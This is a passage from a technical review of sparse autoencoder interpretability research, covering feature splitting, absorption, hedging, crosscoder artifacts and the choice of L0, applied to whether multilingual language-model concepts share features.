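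They also compared when the latents fire, which is a better guide. Using a threshold of 0.7 again, but for the correlation between activations, they found that 60% of the latents survived for one model and 66% for the other. A latent that fires in five equally frequent languages has a correlation of about 0.45 with a variant that fires in one of them, so this comparison would detect the split. It could miss the split if half of the concept's occurrences were in English, since the correlation with the English variant would then be about 0.71.

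### Looking for the common part

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed two methods that could help show whether a dictionary's separate French and Spanish latents for a concept have anything in common, although they were not studying languages.

The first is *SAE stitching*, which compares a large dictionary with a small one by moving latents between them. If adding a latent from the large dictionary to the small one reduces the reconstruction error, the latent supplies information that the small dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a *novel latent*. If the error increases, the small dictionary already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Such a latent is a *reconstruction latent*, and it has to replace its counterparts in the small dictionary.

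There are far too many combinations to try, so Leask and colleagues classify latents by their decoder vectors. A latent $i$ in the large dictionary counts as novel if

$$\max_j\, \cos\!\left(d_i^{\,\text{large}},\, d_j^{\,\text{small}}\right) < \theta$$

They set $\theta$ to 0.7 for eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries, which have between 768 and 98,304 latents, and to 0.4 for two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries.

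*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, compares the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries and classifies 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one as novel. When added one at a time, 628 of these reduced the error. Of the other 879 latents, 598 increased the error and 281 reduced it, so the threshold is a useful guide but misclassifies a fair number of latents. Adding all 657 novel latents together cut the error by almost 10%.

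Stitching would work well on the five-language illustration. Each variant has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the single latent in the small dictionary, so all five would count as reconstruction latents. Adding the French variant while keeping the single latent would raise the unexplained share in French from 16% to 84%, because both latents supply the common part. Replacing the single latent with all five variants would reduce that share to zero.

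If the five languages instead had nothing in common, and the small dictionary had a single latent midway between five perpendicular directions, that latent's cosine similarity with each variant would be only 0.45. Adding the French variant would reduce the unexplained share in French from 80% to 20%. The two cases are easy to tell apart, although the large dictionary has five language-specific latents in both.

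Bussmann and Leask describe a real split with much the same geometry. A single weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary became latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent dictionary, alongside some that covered several days. The weekday latent was close to the average of the single-day latents.

The method could still miss a common part. If the language-specific part were more than about 1.3 times as large as the common part, the five variants would fall below the threshold and count as novel.

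The second method is the *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE. Leask and colleagues wanted to know whether the latents of a large dictionary are combinations of simpler ones. Their example is a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates one latent instead of two. A latent for "bridge in French" would similarly combine a concept with a language.

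Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary. It used about four meta-latents for each vector. The vector for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

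A meta-SAE with 1,020 latents, applied to the 20,000 variants of 1,000 concepts in 20 languages, could in principle recover each concept and each language as a separate meta-latent. The meta-latent for "bridge" would be active on the decoder vectors of all the "bridge" variants and would account for 80% of the squared length of each. That would be strong evidence that the variants overlap, and the meta-latent for French would identify the part of the French variant's decoder vector that is specific to French.

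Real results would be less tidy. The meta-SAE of Leask and colleagues explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the part of a concept that the languages share might lie in the unexplained 45%. A meta-SAE also has its own dictionary size and sparsity setting, so it can split or blend features as an ordinary SAE does.

The geometry also can't establish whether the model uses the common part. With $e = 1$, the directions $c + e\,u_i$ are at 60 degrees to each other, just like the three plural directions in the earlier example of false sharing. Both methods would find a common part in either case.

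### Different runs, different divisions

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two runs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a latent as present in both runs if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

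Only 42% of the latents met this standard in two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for the small model Pythia-160M. Across nine runs, about 35% of the latents still appeared in only one. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, shared 30% of their latents. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries, and higher for L1 dictionaries than for TopK ones. Many latents that appeared in only one run were still easy to interpret.

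In a follow-up study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 to examine where the disagreement lies. Using a looser rule that compares only decoder vectors, they found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. About half of the latents reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. Longer training reduced this unstable group only to about 8%. Removing unstable latents harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

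The unstable latents from different runs occupied nearly the same subspace, but each run divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing.

Per-language variants of one concept are likely to be crowded in this way. If the dictionary has fewer latents for the concept than there are languages, one run might group French with Spanish and another might group French with Italian, with almost no difference in error. A division between languages that appears in one run is therefore weak evidence of a division in the model.

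High agreement between runs would not be conclusive either. The French and Spanish variants in the illustration have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so a rule that compares only decoder vectors would match one with the other. Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter because it also compares encoder vectors, which can differ much more. The direct check is whether the matched latents fire in the same languages.

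### Are the finer distinctions real?

Bricken and colleagues saw splitting as more than a by-product of the training objective. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary summarises each cluster. The base64 latents support this, since the difference between letters and digits affected what the model predicted next. Similarly, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose favoured continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower latent for machine learning text, from a larger dictionary, favoured "dataset" and "classifier".

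By the same reasoning, a latent for "bridge" in French could reflect a real distinction. The model has to continue a French sentence with French words, and *pont* can also mean the deck of a ship. But the French and English representations can have a real difference and still share a large part, just as letters and digits in base64 lead to mostly the same predictions.

If the French latent contains nothing beyond "bridge" and "French", the split has only combined two things that the model represents separately, as in the blue square example. If it contains more, perhaps because "pont" also means a ship's deck, the larger dictionary captures something that a common latent and a language latent would miss. Bricken and colleagues noticed that features merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so the latents do not form a simple tree of increasingly precise features.

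A third possibility is that the features reflect real differences, but these differences are gradual and have no sharp boundaries. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values form a range or a cycle, such as temperatures, years and days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for these concepts lay along curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly.

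An SAE can represent a curve with a few latents that fire together and span the space around it, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes. The dictionaries mostly fell between these two patterns, with many overlapping and partly redundant latents. Each latent responds to something real, but the boundaries between them depend on the dictionary. Several arrangements can cover the same curve, which may be one reason different seeds give different latents.

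The experiments did not cover languages, and it is an open question whether the versions of a concept in different languages form a manifold. If they do, with Spanish next to Portuguese and Italian a little further away, a dictionary might divide them in several equally good ways. Any count of the languages that share the concept would then depend on which division the dictionary learned.

Bhalla and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about stitching and meta-SAEs. For colours, days and temperatures, they could tell which latents belonged to the same concept from statistics on which latents tend to fire together or tend not to, but not from the similarity of decoder vectors. A low cosine similarity between the French and Spanish latents for "bridge" would therefore not prove that they are unrelated.

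Those statistics are harder to use for languages. Most text is in one language, so a French latent will rarely fire alongside a Spanish one, whether or not they represent the same concept.

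## How sparsity makes a shared feature miss particular languages

A general latent can remain in a large dictionary and still have gaps. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. A latent in layer 3 fired on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Another latent, which fired on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, represented both the word and its initial S. Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption. A latent for the plural could have the same kind of gap in French.

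### The missing S in "short"

To find out where the S information was encoded, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the model's activations. The probe's weights give a direction for "starts with S". The decoder vector of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

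They then prompted Gemma for the first letter of "short" and set each latent's activation to zero in turn. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for S by more than 6 relative to the average score of the other letters. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. After they removed the S direction from the "short" latent, zeroing that latent no longer had a significant effect.

So Gemma did represent the S in "short" and use it, even though the latent that a researcher would label "starts with S" did not activate on that word.

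### Why the training loss favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues call two features a hierarchy if one, the child, occurs only when the other, the parent, also occurs. For example, "is the word 'short'" is a child of "starts with S", which is also true of many other words. They prove that absorption lowers the training loss for such a pair.

Let $p$ be the parent's direction and $q$ the child's, perpendicular and each of length one. The model's activation is $p$ when only the parent is present and $p + q$ when both are. The proof considers a family of dictionaries with two latents, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

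$$w_1 = p - \delta q, \quad w_2 = q, \qquad d_1 = p, \quad d_2 = q + \delta p$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the encoder vectors, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the decoder vectors. There are no biases. If only the parent is present, the first latent has an activation of 1 and the second is silent, so the reconstruction is $p$. If both are present, the activations are

$$f_1 = (p - \delta q)\cdot(p + q) = 1 - \delta, \qquad f_2 = q \cdot (p + q) = 1$$

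and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (q + \delta p) = p + q$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$. The L1 penalty is 1 when the parent is alone and $2 - \delta$ when both are present. With $P_{\text{alone}}$ and $P_{\text{both}}$ as the probabilities of the two cases, the average penalty is

$$P_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + P_{\text{alone}}$$

This falls at a rate of $P_{\text{both}}$ as $\delta$ rises and reaches its minimum at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent does not activate whenever the child is present.

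In the proof, $d_2$ grows longer as $\delta$ increases, which accounts for part of the reduction in the penalty. If decoder vectors have a fixed length of one, full absorption lowers the penalty only from 2 to about 1.41, as in the earlier example with *houses*. The conclusion still holds because the penalty keeps falling as $\delta$ increases.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee that training will find this solution. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does by training an SAE with four latents on artificial data built from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the decoder vector of the child's latent combined the directions of both features. The SAE had a latent for every feature, so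 a shortage of latents can't explain the result.

Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers varied the parent's strength slightly, its latent fired at 0.22 on a typical case with both features, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. When they let the child occur without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on a typical case with both. A researcher who ignores weak activations could therefore miss cases where the parent's latent does fire.

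A TopK dictionary limits how many latents can be active on each input, so absorption makes room for another latent, which can reduce the error elsewhere. In another test on artificial data, Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a closely related BatchTopK SAE, which applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs.

### Measuring absorption

For real models, Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on the first letters of tokens, where the right answer is always known:

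1. Train a probe for each letter and find the main latents for that letter. If adding a latent clearly improves the classification, it counts as a main latent too. This allows for ordinary splits, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer on these tokens.
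4. Count a token as a case of absorption if one latent's effect exceeds all others by at least 1.0 and its decoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers applied this to Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. This is expected, since a wider dictionary has more specific latents that can absorb a general one, and a stricter limit on active latents increases the benefit of using one fewer. Absorption also occurred in L1 dictionaries for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B.

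The true absorption rates are probably higher, because the metric ignores partial absorption and cases in which several latents together absorb the general one. The metric also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because in later layers the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but makes latents less precise. In low-L0 dictionaries, first-letter latents rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many correct tokens, while in high-L0 dictionaries they missed fewer tokens but fired on more wrong ones. For a multilingual concept, a higher L0 might therefore fill a gap in French but also make the latent fire on unrelated French text, which would look like sharing too. The best L0 also differed between letters, so no single value is likely to suit every concept.

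### From first letters to French plurals

The same argument applies to languages if "plural" is the parent and "plural in French" is the child. Suppose a model has one direction $p$ for the plural in five languages, and French plurals also have a direction $q$ that occurs nowhere else. French accounts for a fifth of all plurals, and the dictionary has one general latent and one French latent for plurals.

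| | No absorption | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latent on a plural in the other four languages | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| General latent on a French plural | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| French latent on a French plural | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents on a French plural | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average L1 penalty per plural | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Full absorption reduces the number of active latents from two to one on a French plural, and from an average of 1.2 to 1.0 over all plurals. Half absorption lowers the L1 penalty but leaves both latents active, so it doesn't make room for another latent under a TopK limit.

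After full absorption, the general latent fires on plurals in four of the five languages but never in French. Its normalised entropy across the five languages is $\ln 4 / \ln 5$, or 0.86, so it still looks broadly multilingual. Its strongest examples would be plurals in several languages, and a researcher might not notice that none were French. The French latent looks entirely language-specific. From the two latents together, a researcher could conclude that French has its own representation of the plural, although the model has the direction $p$ in all five languages.

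This argument would not apply if $q$ were a direction for French text in general, because that direction also occurs on singular nouns and so is not a child of "plural". Even then, a dictionary with a spare latent could use it to combine "French" and "plural", like the latent for a blue square in the previous section, and the general latent could again be inactive on French plurals.

If absorption is the reason for the silence in French, there should be other signs of it:

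- A probe for the plural that researchers train on the other four languages should also work in French.
- Some latent that fires on French plurals should have a decoder vector that lies partly along $p$. The cosine similarity would be 0.71 in the illustration, but it could be far lower if the latent represents much else, as in the case of "short".
- Zeroing that latent should make the model less likely to choose plural verbs in French. This effect should disappear if researchers remove $p$ from the latent first.

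If the model simply has no direction $p$ in French, the probe should fail and no latent should pass the other two checks.

The latent that absorbs the plural could be specific to one word rather than cover all of French, as absorbing latents in Gemma often were. For example, latents for *maisons* and *yeux* could each absorb the plural, and the general plural latent would then miss those words but still fire on other French plurals. Because most words belong to one language, these gaps could give each language a different miss rate, even if the dictionary has no latent for "plural in French".

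### Why rare languages need another explanation

Absorption requires a specific latent, and a dictionary is unlikely to learn one for something that almost never appears in its training data. The proof is consistent with this, because absorption reduces the sparsity penalty in proportion to $P_{\text{both}}$, the frequency of the child feature.

Suppose 5% of tokens in every language are plural nouns. If French makes up 2% of the dictionary's training text, a latent for French plurals would fire once in a thousand tokens. If Serbian makes up 0.001%, a latent for Serbian plurals would fire once in two million. Absorbing the plural in Serbian would improve sparsity only one two-thousandth as much as in French, and the latent used for it could be far more useful for something else.

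Absorption should therefore cause the most gaps in languages that are common in the training text. English could well have the most, since its words are the most likely to have their own latents. A general latent that fires reliably in English but misses many cases in a rare language doesn't fit this pattern, which is relevant to the Serbian miss rates in a later section. Such misses may instead occur because the model represents the concept more weakly in the rare language, keeping the latent's score below its threshold, or because the encoder fits that language badly when the dictionary's training data included so little of it.

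Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only on a spelling task with tokens in the English alphabet, so their rates don't show how often absorption follows language boundaries. There may be no published absorption rate that compares languages.

Chanin and colleagues suggest a variant of their metric that would suit such a comparison. Instead of measuring a latent's effect on the model's answer, it measures how much of the probe direction $v$ in the activation $x$ comes from that latent:

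$$\frac{f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot v)}{x \cdot v}$$

In the illustration, the French latent supplies half of the plural direction at half absorption and all of it at full absorption. This version works in every layer and doesn't need prompts with one-token answers, which would be hard to match across many languages. However, it gives no evidence that the model uses the direction.

### Crosscoders can make shared latents look specific

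Sparsity can cause a related error in a *crosscoder*, a dictionary trained jointly on several conditions, such as languages or models. A crosscoder computes one set of latent activations from all the conditions together, but each latent has a separate decoder vector for each condition $c$:

$$\hat{x}^{\,c} = b^{\,c} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\,c}$$

Crosscoders seem ideal for finding shared features. In a crosscoder for English and French, a latent for plurals would count as shared if its decoder vectors were long in both languages, and as specific to English if its French vector had a length near zero.

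Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that this inference can be wrong. They compared two models, the base version of Gemma 2 2B and the version trained for chat, but their argument carries over to languages. The usual L1 penalty for latent $j$ is its activation times the summed lengths of its decoder vectors:

$$f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\,\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\,\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

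One problem is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose the plural has a strength of 1 in English and 0.2 in French, and the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.5. The sum of squared error and sparsity penalty is smallest when the latent's contribution in each language is $\lambda/2 = 0.25$ below the true strength, or zero if that would be negative. The English contribution shrinks to 0.75 and the French one falls to zero. The latent then looks specific to English, although the model represents the plural along the same direction in both languages.

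The other problem, *latent decoupling*, can occur even when the strengths are equal. One shared latent with an activation of 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2. An English-only latent and a French-only latent that fire on the same inputs also have a total penalty of 2 and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the L1 loss doesn't favour the shared latent.

Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK for crosscoders because it doesn't penalise the length of decoder vectors, so a weak contribution is less likely to shrink to zero. It also favours one shared latent over two specific ones, because the pair takes up two of the limited number of active latents.

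### Latent scaling

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling*. They take a latent that looks specific to the chat model and ask how well its chat direction explains the activations of the base model. For each model $c$, they find the scale $\beta$ that gives the best fit:

$$\beta_j^{\,c} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\,\text{chat}} - y_i^{\,c} \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\,\text{chat}}}$$

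When $y$ is the model's activations, a ratio near 0 means that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that its direction is equally present in both models. Using the crosscoder's reconstruction error as $y$ instead reveals shrinkage, because the error still contains the missing contribution. Using the reconstruction reveals decoupling, because other latents have supplied the same direction. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

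In the shrinkage example, the English error contains 0.25 of the plural direction and the French error contains 0.2. The error ratio is 0.8, far above the cutoff, so latent scaling would correctly reject the claim that the latent is specific to English.

Most of the 3,176 latents that looked specific to the chat model in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma failed the test. Most of the apparently chat-specific latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed, with error ratios close to zero.

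Minder and colleagues also tested how the latents affect behaviour. They added chat latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the real chat model's. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the selected latents with the most chat-specific decoder lengths closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens evaluated, and the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, decoder lengths did not identify the latents that mattered, but latent scaling did.

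However, BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models. Its total benefit is 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a latent specific to one model that reduces the error there by 1.0. The bias could be stronger with more conditions. In a crosscoder for five languages, a latent that reduced the error by only 0.3 in each would still have a total benefit of 1.5. BatchTopK may therefore favour weakly shared latents over ones that are important in a single language.

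Minder and colleagues removed this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. More latents then looked chat-specific, but decoupling also increased, and the number of genuinely chat-specific latents did not increase.

### ChronoLens and the null crosscoder

In *CHRONOLENS*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) studied how political language has changed since 1803, mainly in parliamentary speeches. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders on activations from four multilingual models, using text in English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish.

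They call a latent shared if its longest decoder vector is at most four times as long as its shortest, specific if its longest is at least four times as long as its second longest, and mixed otherwise. They then apply latent scaling to the specific latents and relabel as shared any whose direction also explains the activations in other languages.

This check would miss a gap in a single language. Suppose a latent has decoder vectors of length 1 in four languages and 0.2 in Turkish. It is not shared, because the ratio of its longest vector to its shortest is 5, and it is not specific, because its two longest vectors are equal in length. It therefore counts as mixed, and the procedure applies latent scaling only to latents initially classified as specific.

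Bhatia and colleagues add a control that would be useful in other studies, a *null crosscoder*. Each training example for the real crosscoder has five positions, one for each language. For the null crosscoder, they fill every position with sentences drawn from all five languages, so the positions no longer correspond to languages. Any latents that look specific to one position must come from the method or from chance. The researchers rely on the distinction between shared and specific latents only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific latents as the null one. Otherwise, they treat the question as open rather than concluding that the languages are alike.

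The choice of sentences still limits what such a crosscoder can show about shared concepts. The five sentences in an example have similar lengths and broad topics, but they are not translations of each other, so a plural subject often occurs in the English sentence and not in the Turkish one, or the reverse. Even if a model represents the plural identically in both languages, the crosscoder may therefore need separate latents for it. The null crosscoder partly corrects for this, since its examples also consist of unrelated sentences, but training on translations would be a more direct way to look for shared concepts.

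### Dictionaries designed to reduce absorption

Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the width or L0 would not be enough to eliminate absorption, and other researchers have since changed the structure of the dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed *Matryoshka SAEs* in 2025. These divide the latents into ordered groups. The first group has to reconstruct the activation on its own, then the first two groups together, and so on:

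$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\lVert x - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the contribution of group $t$. Suppose the general plural latent is in the first group and the French one is in the second. The activation on a French plural is $p + q$, which has a squared length of 2. The first group's error is 2 if the general latent doesn't fire, and 1 if it does, because only $q$ is then left out. Not firing on French plurals therefore now adds to the reconstruction loss, even though the full dictionary could reconstruct the activation perfectly.

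This protection depends on the order of the latents. If both latents are in the first group, the group can reconstruct French plurals perfectly with the French latent alone, so training favors absorption as much as before. This is most likely for common languages, where absorption is also most likely. A small first group may also blend features that a larger dictionary would separate (see the next section).

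*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter rule by arranging the latents in a tree and letting each one fire only if its parent also fires. It combines this rule with the same kind of loss as in Matryoshka SAEs. If a French plural latent were placed under a general plural latent, it could fire only when the general one also fired.

Cao and colleagues compared the designs on GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of about 24,000 latents with L0 between 32 and 80. On the first-letter task, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption rates, both lower than those of ordinary TopK dictionaries. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs, but with about 49,000 the two were roughly equal. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. A fourth design, based on matching pursuit, had the best reconstruction of all but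 more absorption than TopK, which shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still have features with gaps.

The main drawback of the tree is unused latents. A latent whose parent rarely fires gets little training and may never become active. Cao and colleagues reduce the problem by periodically moving inactive latents to parents that need more children. In one test, about 8% of the latents in the tree's third layer were inactive without this step, and almost none were inactive with it. They still list the high number of inactive latents, compared with other designs, as a limitation.

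The rule also only requires the parent's activation to be above zero. Cao and colleagues found a latent for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" that also fired weakly on political words such as "Republican", where another latent represented the actual meaning. If a general plural latent fired this weakly in French, it would pass a simple firing test but contribute little to the representation of French plurals.

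Another drawback of the tree for multilingual features is that each latent has only one parent. A latent for French plurals could sensibly belong under "plural" or "French". If training puts it under "French", the rule does nothing to keep the general plural latent active.

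## How small dictionaries and wrong sparsity settings merge separate features

A Matryoshka SAE protects its general latents by making a small group of latents reconstruct the activation on its own. But a small group can't have a latent for everything the model represents, so it is prone to feature hedging, the blending of correlated features in one latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, gave this problem its name. (Chanin and Dulka had also worked on the absorption study.)

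### One latent for two features

In their simplest test, Chanin and colleagues used artificial data with two perpendicular features of length one and a dictionary with a single latent. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs. Ideally, the latent would represent only this feature.

| Relation between the features | Second feature active when the first is | Second feature active when the first is not | What the latent learned |
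|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature |
| Second occurs only with the first | 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The same kind of blend, or only the first if the L1 penalty is strong |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

When the two features were positively correlated, the latent blended them at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. A blended latent also fires when the second feature occurs alone, and a strong L1 penalty discourages this extra firing. The penalty didn't help in the other two cases, because if the second feature never occurs alone, blending it in causes no extra firing, and neither does subtracting it.

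With two latents, the dictionary recovered both correlated features exactly, even with the weak penalty. The shortage of latents was therefore the cause. (If the second feature occurs only with the first, a second latent leads to absorption instead.)

### Why a blend has a lower error

Suppose that the first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with the second on 10%. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the latent and the first feature, measured towards the second. If the latent has the same encoder and decoder vector and there are no biases, the expected squared error is

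$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the error from tilting the latent when only the first feature is present, and the second is the error when both are present. For a small angle $\theta$, the first term grows with $\theta^2$ while the second falls in proportion to $\theta$, so some tilt always reduces the total error. The total is lowest at about 17 degrees, where it is 0.07, compared with 0.1 for a latent that matches the first feature exactly. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for these probabilities and found that an L1 coefficient of 0.1 did not shift the minimum.

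### Evidence from real language models

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the existing latent.

They trained a dictionary, added 64 latents and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same text, and took the difference $\delta_i$ between the two versions of each old decoder vector. The *hedging degree* measures how much of this difference lies in the space of the new latents, minus the amount expected for random directions:

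$$h = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \Big( \lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{new}}) \rVert - \lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{random}}) \rVert \Big)$$

They used decoder vectors because absorption by a new latent should change the old latent's encoder vector but not its decoder vector.

In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with widths from 128 to 65,536, the hedging degree was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and it was above zero even in the largest dictionary. L0 mattered much less than width, although BatchTopK dictionaries with a very low L0 had somewhat more hedging.

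In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 fired on references to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most to it fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a link to a stylesheet but has other uses too. This fits the case of a feature that occurs only together with a more general one.

The measurements show that new latents take over part of what old ones represented, but not that the new latents are closer to the model's own features. If a new Spanish latent for "bridge" took over the Spanish part of a shared latent, the hedging degree would be positive whether the old latent had blended two model features or the new one had split a single feature.

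Artificial data avoids this ambiguity. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built activations from 16,384 known features, with correlations and hierarchies among them, and trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on these activations. It scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which combines misses and false alarms into one score where 1 is perfect. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88, while supervised probes averaged 0.97 on the most frequent features. Stronger correlations between features improved the dictionaries' reconstructions but slightly lowered their F1, as would be expected if latents were blending correlated features.

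### Too few or too many active latents

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature and still blend features if too few latents can fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this using dictionaries with 50 latents and data with 50 perpendicular features that have random correlations. An average input has 11 active features.

With L0 set to 11, the dictionary learned every feature correctly. With L0 at 5, every latent blended features, and the latents for the most frequent features were particularly bad. With L0 at 18, some latents also blended features, but many still matched a single feature.

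At the low setting, the wrong dictionary also had a lower reconstruction error. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary built from the 50 true directions and held to the same L0 of 5. Researchers who chose between the two by reconstruction error would reject the correct one.

The reason is much the same as with a single latent. If two features are present but only one of their latents can fire, tilting that latent towards the other feature recovers part of what is missing. In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, the researchers started the latents in the correct directions and set L0 to 1.8, but training still moved them away. Each latent gained a positive component of features positively correlated with its own and a negative component of features negatively correlated with its own. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix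 them.

If L0 starts too low, raising it later in training may not correct the latents. Many latents were still wrong at the end of training when L0 rose from 2 to 11, but the dictionary learned the correct features when L0 fell from 20 to 11.

Dictionaries can also fail in ways other than merging features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 dictionaries on artificial data with nested features, covering 10 of 165 planned combinations of nesting, sparsity penalty and width. None recovered all the features, and none merged them as theory predicts for the best possible solution. The dictionaries reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with about ten times too many active latents, most of them far from any true feature. This looks more like what happens when L0 is too high. It also means that a proof about the minimum of the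 loss can't establish what training will produce.

### Finding a suitable L0

No one can count the active features in a real model, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a substitute, the average similarity between decoder vectors:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left| \cos(d_i, d_j) \right|$$

Blended latents contain pieces of the same features, so their decoder vectors are more alike. In the test with 50 features, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

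The researchers then trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. In a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, classifiers that use only a few latents also performed best near an L0 of about 200. Most public dictionaries the researchers checked had an L0 below 100.

The method is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one, because the curve can be almost flat over a wide range above 200. There may also be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 in Gemma, some latents seemed purer and others more mixed.

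Some multilingual studies use much sparser dictionaries. Karne selected dictionaries with an L0 between 10 and 20 for Gemma 3 27B, and Andrylie and colleagues used dictionaries that allow 32 active latents per token. The figure of 200 doesn't prove that these settings are too low, because it comes from a different model than Karne's and from the residual stream, whereas Andrylie and colleagues used MLP outputs. But it does give such studies a reason to check for blending.

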